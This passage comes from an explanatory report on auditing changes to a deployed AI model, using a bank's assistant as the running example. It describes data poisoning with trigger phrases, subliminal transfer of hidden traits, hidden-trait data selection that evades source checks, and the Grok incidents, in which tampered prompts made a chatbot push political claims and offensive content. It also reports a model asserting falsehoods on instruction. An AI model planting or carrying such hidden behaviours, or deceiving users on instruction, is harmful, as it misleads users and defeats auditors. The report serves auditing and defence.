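None of this tests the claim that removing data lowered the score. Outsiders can compare K3.1 Pro with K3, whose hacking abilities the British institute and its American counterpart examined in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But on Moonshot's figures that comparison would show a large increase, because the extra training added far more skill than the cuts removed. An auditor would instead have to compare K3.1 Pro with the uncut version, which scored 90.5%. This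 would require access to that version, the test tasks, and records showing that the two training runs differed only in the removed material. If the uncut version also trained for longer, part of the 9.5-point difference would be due to that. The auditor might also want to know how long the effect lasts, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on hacking material again. Outsiders could test this without Moonshot's help.

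### Adding a few documents

Data poisoning means adding documents to a training set to change what the model does. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker seems to need a roughly fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on more than twenty times as much text. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the result may not hold for subtler ones or for much larger models.

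If it does hold, reading a sample of the data is a poor defence. When k of N documents are poisoned, a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, an auditor who reads a million at random has a 22% chance of seeing at least one. For the bank's 200,000 transcripts, reading 1,000 gives a 71% chance if 250 are poisoned. An auditor can also have a language model read everything, as agents that inspect whole datasets do. All of this assumes that the reader would recognise a poisoned document.

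### Documents that describe a behaviour

Recognition is already harder with synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour rather than demonstrations. The developer first writes a short account of what the model should learn, for example that the bank's assistant always brings up the savings account. A language model then uses it to write thousands of varied documents, such as news stories, internal memos and forum posts, which mention the claim in passing or discuss it at length. Finally, the developer trains the model on these documents as in its original training, computing the loss on every token because there is no customer's question to leave out.

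The modified model may then bring up the savings account on its own, although the data contained no conversation in which an assistant did so. Models can apply what they have learned about a named character when a prompt gives them that character's name. AuditBench relied on this by naming its fictitious assistant in each model's system prompt.

An auditor who searches such a dataset for bad answers will find none, so they should also search for statements about the assistant, which are at least in plain language. Emergent misalignment is harder to foresee from the data. A reader can often see that the advice or code is bad, but the text doesn't mention the broader bad behaviour that results from training on it.

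### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that looks unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) illustrates the usual set-up. One copy of a model, the teacher, gets a system prompt that makes it obsessed with cats. It then continues sequences of numbers, producing outputs such as "845, 778, 982". The researchers fine-tune a second copy, the student, on these sequences without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

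The number sequences never mention cats, so no one would spot the problem by reading them. The prompt slightly changes the probabilities of all the teacher's next tokens, including digits. This change isn't visible in any single sequence, but it creates a statistical pattern across thousands of them. When the student learns to reproduce the pattern, its weights may shift in a direction that also makes it favour cats. This explanation fits the finding that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, since the same shift in weights would change another model's behaviour differently.

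*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites experiments in which more worrying traits passed to the student, including misaligned behaviour and changed sentiment towards political figures. It also cites a case of a trait passing between different models, which can happen when the teacher is asked about many subjects. So if the bank had a language model write practice conversations under a prompt that praised the savings account, and then deleted every mention of the account, the assistant might still pick up the preference.

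The effect is far from universal. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hu and colleagues found very little change in two Llama 3 models under the standard training recipe.

### Finding the prompt behind the data

Hu and colleagues found a way to read such data. They first observe that the cat experiment is a special case of context distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers under a prompt and then trains the model to give the same answers without it. A company might do this to avoid processing a long system prompt with every message. The cat experiment does the same with questions unrelated to the prompt.

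Let θ₀ be the original parameters and s* the prompt that produced the data. The teacher's answers y come from p(y | x; θ₀, s*). The average loss of a model with parameters θ and prompt s on those answers is

L(θ, s) = E[−log p(y | x; θ, s)]

where E is the average over questions and the teacher's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps s fixed and changes θ to reduce this loss. Hu and colleagues keep the weights at θ₀ and look for the prompt s that reduces it most. For any prompt, the loss splits into two parts:

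L(θ₀, s) = E[H(p(· | x; θ₀, s*))] + E[KL(p(· | x; θ₀, s*) ‖ p(· | x; θ₀, s))]

The first part, the entropy H, measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and doesn't depend on s. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under s are from those under s*. It is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no prompt can fit the data better than the one that produced it.

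For example, suppose the cat prompt makes the teacher continue a sequence with 7 in 60% of cases and with 3 in 40%, while an empty prompt makes the two equally likely. The average loss on the teacher's answers is 0.673 under the cat prompt and 0.693 under the empty one. Any other split between 7 and 3 also gives a loss above 0.673. The difference of 0.02 is small, but over thousands of sequences it adds up to strong evidence.

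The argument so far leaves open whether a second prompt might fit equally well. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues extend a 2026 theorem by Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues. It says, in effect, that if training began from suitably random parameters and took finitely many gradient steps, then with probability one two different prompts never give exactly the same output probabilities. The theorem treats the parameters as exact real numbers, while computers round them. The whole argument further assumes

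- the average over all possible data, where an auditor has only a finite sample,
- answers drawn directly from the model's probabilities, with no filtering afterwards,
- a search that can examine every possible prompt.

Real experiments meet none of the three conditions. Hu and colleagues used 10,000 samples per dataset and removed badly formatted ones, and nobody knows how to search all prompts. Two prompts can also differ so little that no realistic amount of data would separate them. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the search but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

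Their search method, SALVE, puts 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt's words and uses gradient descent to find the values that best fit the data, with the model's weights frozen. People can't read these vectors, so SALVE then prompts the model to put them into words, with requests such as "Reply with your system prompt and nothing else."

The model often produces a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant. SALVE therefore builds the prompt one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial prompts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 results as system prompts on 256 training examples. It keeps the four with the lowest loss for the next round, and after 12 rounds it returns the best prompt found.

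Hu and colleagues tested this on data from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four favourite animals: cat, dog, eagle and owl. They ran each method five times per animal and measured the loss on examples that the search hadn't used. The last column of the table shows how often the model names the right animal when given each prompt.

| Prompt or search method | Held-out loss | Recovered prompts that name the animal | Model names the animal |
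|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE without sentence-by-sentence search | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 0 of 20 | 6% |
| GCG, fluent variant | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
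| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GBDA, fluent variant | 0.558 | 0 of 20 | 8% |

Five ordinary prompt-search methods, two of which were also tested in a variant that favours fluent text, never produced a prompt that named the animal. One of them, OPRO, uses a language model to propose prompts, and on the cat data it produced "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver." The other four use gradients to choose tokens. LARGO, an older method on which SALVE builds, also turns adjustable vectors into words and does nearly as well as SALVE. The success therefore comes mostly from turning vectors into words, and SALVE's more careful search adds little on these datasets.

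SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between the empty prompt and the true one. But GBDA closed 63% of it with gibberish, so a prompt can achieve a low loss and still be unreadable to an auditor. One of SALVE's prompts for the cat data describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had hardly any effect on the student, so the data contained information that the usual training had failed to pick up. When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, the Llama 3 students acquired the preference too. Training only the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, also strengthened the effect, which suggests that subliminal learning doesn't depend entirely on the usual LoRA adapters. An auditor who fine-tunes a test model on a dataset and sees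 no change therefore can't conclude that the dataset is safe for another model or another training method.

A dataset can acquire a hidden trait even if nobody writes a word of it. Logit-linear selection, which Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from existing pairs of answers, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It scores each pair by how much a chosen prompt s* increases a model's preference for y⁺:

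w = [log p(y⁺ | x; s*) − log p(y⁻ | x; s*)] − [log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)]

Removing data from a training set can add a behaviour to the model. Hu and colleagues had a model score 740,000 preference pairs, once with a prompt for flattery and once with a prompt for malice, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs each time. Preference fine-tuning on the selected pairs produced the prompted trait, even in models unrelated to the scoring model. Every pair came from a public dataset, so an auditor who checked each pair's source would find nothing wrong.

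For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which a second language model could usually guess the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts were almost always generic. This is an encouraging sign that false alarms are rare, but Hu and colleagues tested only these random controls and datasets built to carry a trait. The recovered prompts can also include invented content, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one prompt from the flattery data.

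SALVE requires the dataset and a model whose gradients the auditor can compute. A regulator with the bank's transcripts could run it on the downloadable original model before any fine-tuning. But no single prompt produced several years of real conversations, so the result would be a rough summary of the strongest tendency in the data and could miss weaker ones.

### Testing whether a model saw particular data

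An auditor may want to know whether a model was trained on a particular document. A customer might ask this about her own chats with the bank. Membership inference tests for this using the model's behaviour. Training lowers the loss on the documents it uses, so an unusually low loss on the customer's chats suggests that the bank trained on them. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so a better measure is how much the loss fell between the reference model and the modified one. Even so, Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests were barely better than guessing on most of the original training data of large models, which are typically trained on each document only once or a few times. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset, which leaves stronger traces.

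Developers often have a language model rewrite the questions in a fine-tuning set to make them clearer. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of determining whether a model trained on the original or the rewritten wording of a question that the auditor knows was in the set. This matters if, for example, the bank has declared that it used its transcripts unaltered.

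Their method, RePro, fine-tunes a shadow model from the same base on a known mixture of original and rewritten questions. It feeds each question and its correct answer to the shadow model and records the loss on the answer's tokens, how often the correct token was among the model's top choices, how far the top choice led the second, and how each of these measurements changed from the base model. A classifier learns from the shadow model which measurements go with rewritten questions, and the auditor then applies it to the model under investigation.

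Yin and colleagues tested RePro on six open-weight models, using school mathematics problems and programming tasks, half of them rewritten. Its AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rewritten example scores higher than a randomly chosen original one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the original questions, RePro caught between 13% and 22% of the rewritten ones. The programming figures are less certain because that benchmark has only 164 tasks, split between the shadow model and the model under test, so 1% of the unaltered ones is less than one task.

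Suppose the bank fine-tuned on 10,000 questions and rewrote half. At the best rate, RePro would correctly flag 1,100 rewritten questions, miss 3,900, and wrongly flag 50 original ones. If the bank had rewritten only 100, the same rates would give 22 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. A flag is therefore poor evidence that a particular question was rewritten. The total number of flags is more useful. RePro would flag about 100 questions if none had been rewritten, so 1,150 flags suggests that someone rewrote much of the data, provided that a threshold set on the shadow model is also right for the bank's model.

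RePro needs the base model, the correct answers, the probability of each answer token and the scores of the model's top choices. It also assumes that the auditor knows which questions were in the training set. A customer who sees only the assistant's replies has none of these probabilities or scores. The regulator could download the base model but would have to get the rest from the bank. A bank willing to provide all of that could also hand over the training file.

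## System instructions: how they act and what happens when they change

The bank can also change its assistant without training, by rewriting the system prompt. This leaves the weights and training records unchanged, so an auditor who examines only those will find no difference.

### Where the prompt enters the computation

Before each answer, a program joins the system prompt and the conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each part begins. The model processes the whole sequence with the same weights, and the parts affect each other in the attention layers. There the model computes three vectors for every token, a query q, a key k and a value v. To update token t, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to t, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights:

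aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d)

oₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If λ is the total weight on the system prompt's tokens, the output splits into two averages, one over the prompt and one over everything else:

oₜ = λ o_prompt + (1 − λ) o_rest

This is the only way the prompt influences later tokens. Some researchers treat the prompt's effect as equivalent to a temporary change of weights, but the stored weights don't change.

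Attention weights add up to one, so a longer conversation leaves less weight for the system prompt unless the model gives its tokens extra weight. If every token scored equally, a 200-token prompt would get 80% of the weight next to a 50-token question, but 5% once the conversation reached 3,800 tokens. Trained models don't weight tokens equally, and can keep drawing on a prompt for a long time. Still, dilution may partly explain why models often fail to follow complex instructions, particularly in long dialogues, a problem that Neumann and colleagues note from earlier research.

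### Ranking the instructions

Nothing in this computation gives the system prompt authority over the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared this to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. It proposed that models defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Developers train models to do this using examples of conflicting instructions. For example, if the system prompt restricts the assistant to banking and the user asks it to ignore that and write a poem, training makes the model more likely to keep to banking.

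The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises how OpenAI's published rules rank the instructions given to its models. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally default guidelines. Untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads, has no authority. Within a level, explicit instructions outrank implicit ones and later instructions outrank earlier ones. If the bank rented an OpenAI model, the bank's prompt would rank as a developer's instruction, above its customers' instructions and below OpenAI's fundamental and system-level rules.

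Training a model to rank the system prompt above user requests only makes some answers more likely; it doesn't block forbidden ones as an operating system blocks a forbidden operation. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, even when it conflicts with the system prompt. The bank's fine-tuning could make this worse, because its transcripts probably show staff doing what customers asked and contain few conflicts with a higher instruction. An auditor can check by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same system prompt and the same attempts to override it.

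A model can also follow its system prompt too readily. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models with system prompt instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. The bank could test for this by putting a false statement about the savings account's fees in the prompt and checking whether the assistant repeats it to customers.

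### What different instructions change inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how far different kinds of prompts alter a model's activations. They gave 17 open-weight models 100 questions, each with no system prompt and then with each of 20 prompts. To compare the activations they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two tables of numbers. Table X has one row for each token and holds a layer's activations without the prompt. Table Y holds the activations for the same tokens with it. After subtracting each column's average, they computed

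CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the tokens keep the same pattern of similarities to one another, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Suppose a layer has only one number per token, and three tokens have the values (1, 0, −1). If a prompt changes them to (2, 0, −2), CKA is still 1, because the pattern is the same at twice the size. If it changes them to (1, −1, 0), CKA falls to 0.25.

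Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average CKA across the questions fell below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average (they give about 300, which doesn't fit their figures). The table shows averages and standard deviations across the 14 smaller models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

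| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

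The gap was also large in bigger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%, and in Qwen-2.5-72B the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts.

Usama and Chang then trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of prompt from the change in activations at a layer. In the 14 smaller models, the classifier was right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% by chance. They conclude that a safety instruction is "seen" but not deeply "acted upon", and that this helps explain why users can often get around safety prompts.

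The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because its 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing. On such questions, a safety prompt requires roughly the answer the model would have given anyway. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking, for example, has little effect when the user asks for a poem. The persona results suggest the same explanation. A prompt to answer as a Shakespearean actor altered 61.2% of layers and one to answer as a kindergarten teacher altered 36.2%, apparently because the first requires answers much further from the model's usual style.

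The same problem affects their most striking result, that the prompt "You have no restrictions" produced almost the same pattern of CKA across layers as the restrictive prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. They concluded that both kinds of prompt use the same pathways, but neither is very relevant to a harmless question. Even on questions where the prompts are relevant, a correlation between layer patterns would show only that they affect the same layers, and they could still push the activations in opposite directions.

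CKA may also be poorly suited to detecting refusal. Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses. If a safety prompt moved every token by the same amount in that direction, subtracting the column averages would remove the change completely and CKA would stay at 1. The classifier could still detect the change because it worked on the differences before any such subtraction. A safety prompt that works might therefore produce high classifier accuracy with almost no change in CKA. Usama and Chang acknowledge that refusing a narrow class of requests may need only a small change near the output.

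They tested whether the altered layers affect behaviour. On ten programming questions, they replaced the activations in the five most altered layers with those from the run without a prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the share of code-like lines in the answer more than the same replacement in the five least altered layers did. This is good evidence about format but not about refusals. A test of the safety claim would count refusals of harmful and borderline requests with and without the safety prompt, then replace activations to see which layers affect refusals.

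The differences between models are more immediately useful to an auditor. Averaged over all the prompts, the share of altered layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The bank therefore can't assume that a prompt it tested on one model will work the same way on the next. For example, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic shortened the prompt of its programming assistant because its newer models worked better with fewer instructions and examples.

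### Bias from facts in the system prompt

A prompt can also have effects that its author didn't intend. Neumann and colleagues tested what six commercial models do when a system prompt contains a fact about the user, such as their religion or politics. They compared system prompts that identified the user as a member of one of 50 demographic groups with user messages that did the same. Each model then described all 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was.

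For each described group, the range is the difference between the most and least negative scores across the 50 kinds of user. A larger average range across groups means that the descriptions depend more on who is asking. The table shows the average range with the fact in the system prompt minus the average range with the fact in the user's message.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
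| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest difference. It described centrists as people who maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information. In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, information about the user moved the rankings further from a baseline without it when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

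Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to position, but the two versions also had different wording. The user's message contained only a statement such as "I am a socialist", while the system prompt added an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that flatters a socialist's view of centrists may be following that instruction. The experiment shows that a short, plausible-looking prompt can make answers depend heavily on the user's identity. Measuring the effect of position alone would require using the same words in both places.

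The bank could run that test if its prompt includes a detail such as a customer's age or nationality. It would ask for the same loan advice with that detail in the system prompt, in the customer's message and in neither, and repeat each version often enough to tell a real difference from chance.

### The Grok incidents

The best-documented public failures caused by prompt changes involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions on its own website and replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports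 that the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. He later deleted the post, but the software developer Simon Willison quotes it. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* instead describes the episode as xAI ordering Grok to suppress criticism of Musk. The prompt's text doesn't show who approved the instruction, so it can't settle the disagreement.

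On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's examples include questions about the name of HBO's streaming service and a baseball player's salary. xAI's statement, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, attributed this to an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised three remedies:

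- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change.
- Further checks would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- A monitoring team would work around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

The company didn't name the person responsible or explain how the edit got past review. Grok's answers didn't help, since its reply to CNBC was that it had no instructions to promote the claim, and its reply to another user after xAI's statement was that a rogue employee had changed its prompts.

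The second crisis came less than two months later. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to its published prompt not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison initially guessed that the new line had caused the posts.

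xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code had pulled a set of old instructions into the reply bot's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with removing parts of the prompt and traced the behaviour to several lines. In one of them, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others had it match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human.

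Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. Those prompts had led him to a different line from the one xAI blamed. Outsiders couldn't check xAI's explanation because they had neither the full prompt nor a way to rerun the experiments. Willison also relays an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt was the whole cause because small wording changes don't make other companies' models produce racist output. Testing this would require running the same prompt on several models and running Grok without it.

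Publication worked better a few days later. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis. xAI published the change on GitHub, so Willison could read the exact wording.

xAI still describes the repository as holding the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. However, the Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that the company had last updated it in December 2025. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatic tracker, also showed no changes for six months. Perhaps the prompts in use didn't change during that time, but an outsider has no way to tell from the repository.

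The listed contents also leave out the prompts for Grok's personas, such as its therapist and romantic companion. Grok's website accidentally exposed those prompts, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One contained an instruction to convince users of conspiracy theories about a secret global cabal. On this evidence, xAI's published prompts are incomplete and probably out of date.

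### Who publishes system prompts

Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts for their deployed models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which covered all of these companies except Mistral, reported the same result. Some prompts outside the main chat products are available. In April 2026, for example, Willison quoted the base instructions for OpenAI's programming agent Codex.

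Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps, including earlier versions, since August 2024, so outsiders can track how they change. Willison (2026), who keeps a daily record of the changes, compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The 5.1 prompt had a long new section forbidding Claude to reproduce song lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

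The published text also contained an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, he got almost exactly that reply. This is strong evidence that Anthropic was using that part of the text.

Outsiders can also test the effects of Anthropic's published system prompts, because Anthropic doesn't apply them to its API, the interface programmers use to access its models. A researcher can send the same questions through the API with the published prompt, without it, and with single lines removed, much as xAI's engineers did internally. The results may still differ from the app's behaviour, because the published text is incomplete.

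Willison noticed that Claude could still describe detailed rules for ending abusive conversations, although its prompt no longer mentioned them. Claude attributed the rules to extra blocks of text that depend on which features a user has switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but the Future of Life Institute also notes that the published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its products Claude Code and Cowork.

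### Arguments over publication

AI Futures Project wants governments to consider requiring companies to publish their system instructions. It argues that a rule in any large market would lead companies to publish everywhere, and that the greater danger is manipulation subtler than the May 2025 edit to Grok's instructions. Users noticed that edit within hours because Grok's replies were absurdly off-topic. An instruction to be slightly kinder to one politician would have been much harder to notice, and detecting such a change from answers alone takes careful statistical testing.

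Companies may object to publishing a system prompt because it can take months to write and a competitor could copy it in a minute, or because it may reveal commercial plans. Confidential disclosure to an auditor or regulator would address most of these concerns. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI already agree to include the system prompt in a confidential report on each model. But such a report wouldn't tell the bank's customers about the instruction to mention the savings account, which is the part that matters to them.

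Publication could also help people misuse a model, since anyone who knows which requests a prompt forbids can look for wording that gets around it. But secrecy is weak protection because prompts can be exposed, as the Grok personas were. Anthropic publishes even its instructions on illegal drugs, so it apparently considers the risk acceptable. The case for secrecy is stronger for a few lines, such as the signs of fraud that the bank's assistant should watch for. The bank could remove those from a public version and show them to an auditor.

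A single fixed prompt often doesn't exist, because software may assemble the text for each conversation from a template, the date, the user's settings and the tools available. Willison suggested that xAI update its repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would keep the published files current, but it might not have revealed the old instructions in July 2025, because they came in through other code. To catch a change like that, a company has to record the assembled text that the model receives. The bank could store this text with each conversation, so that an auditor investigating a complaint can read the instructions behind the answer.

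## How fine-tuning and prompting differ in effect

A bank can get its assistant to mention a savings account by training it on transcripts that do so or by adding a line to the system prompt. In experiments, the same information often leads to different answers depending on whether the model got it through training or in a prompt. A theorem from 2025 shows that for any one token, a prompt has exactly the effect of a small change to the weights. But that change differs from token to token, so the theorem doesn't make prompting equivalent to fine-tuning.

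### A prompt as a change of weights

In each layer, attention first blends information from the context into a token's vector. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out how to change W so that the layer's output without the prompt matches its original output with the prompt.

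Let a be the attention output for some token without the prompt, and a + δ the output with it. With the prompt, the multiplication gives W(a + δ). The changed matrix must therefore satisfy

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = Wδ. Many matrices meet this condition, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a, which must not be zero. To check the formula, multiply ΔW by a. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels it, which leaves Wδ. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as it did with the prompt. Because ΔW is a column times a row, it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapters.

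For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is a + δ, so the patched layer reproduces the prompt's effect.

A second token has a = (0, 1). Multiplying the same ΔW by this vector gives (0, 0), so the patched layer treats the token as if there were no prompt. If the prompt shifts this token by (1, 0), the token needs a different patch, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

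Adding the two patches gives one matrix that works for both tokens. However, that matrix also shifts a third token, with a = (1, 1), by (1, 1), whatever the prompt does to it. If the prompt doesn't shift the third token, no fixed matrix is right for all three. In a real model, the attention weights depend on each token through an exponential, so the shifts need not follow one linear rule. Dherin and colleagues therefore conclude that a single fixed update can't exactly represent a prompt in general.

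The model never computes these patches. To calculate one, someone must first run the model with the prompt to find δ, so they can't use the formula to predict what a new prompt will do. Dherin and colleagues also rewrite the patches for longer and longer prompts as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way. Their experiment is more informative. In a small model trained on linear regression, the patches and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. But gradient descent solves linear regression well, so the similarity may not extend to a page of instructions about banking.

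The original theorem relied on a constant term at the end of the MLP, a term that models such as Gemma and Llama lack. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) extended the theorem to these models. Its method patches two weight matrices and a scaling vector in each layer, working through the layers in order, so that each patched layer passes on exactly what the original would have with the prompt. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues tested this on two Gemma 3 models, using a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched models gave almost the same probabilities as the originals did with it, although low-precision arithmetic made the basic method unstable.

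To reproduce a prompt's effect by changing weights, they had to calculate new patches for every predicted token, though they note that changing only the last layer would be enough in principle. The equivalence is therefore less surprising, since anyone free to choose new weights for every token could reproduce almost any output, whether or not it came from a prompt. Fine-tuning has to produce one set of weights for all tokens.

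### Writing a prompt into the weights

A fixed patch can still be a useful approximation. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, ran Gemma 3 1B on examples of a task with and without an instruction, recorded aᵢ and δᵢ for many tokens, and chose the matrix with the smallest total squared error:

ΔW = (Σᵢ Wδᵢ aᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹

For the three tokens in the example above, this gives a matrix with the rows (−1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3). The matrix shifts the first token by (−1/3, 2/3), whereas the prompt shifts it by (0, 1). It also shifts the third token by (1/3, 1/3), although the prompt doesn't change that token. A permanent patch can thus be too weak where the prompt matters and still affect text that the prompt wouldn't have changed.

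Mazzawi and colleagues also add the average shift as a fixed vector. The table shows how often the model was right with the instruction in its context and with only the patch.

| Task | Instruction in context | Patch only |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
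| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling an invented dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patch worked best where one rule covers every case. Naming capitals requires a different fact for each country, which may be why accuracy fell so much on that task. Accuracy on the invented dictionary also fell considerably when the questions used a different template from the one used to calculate the patch. Context distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own prompted answers, is a more common way to make a prompt permanent, and it must also produce a single set of weights that works for every question.

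### What a model infers from the same facts

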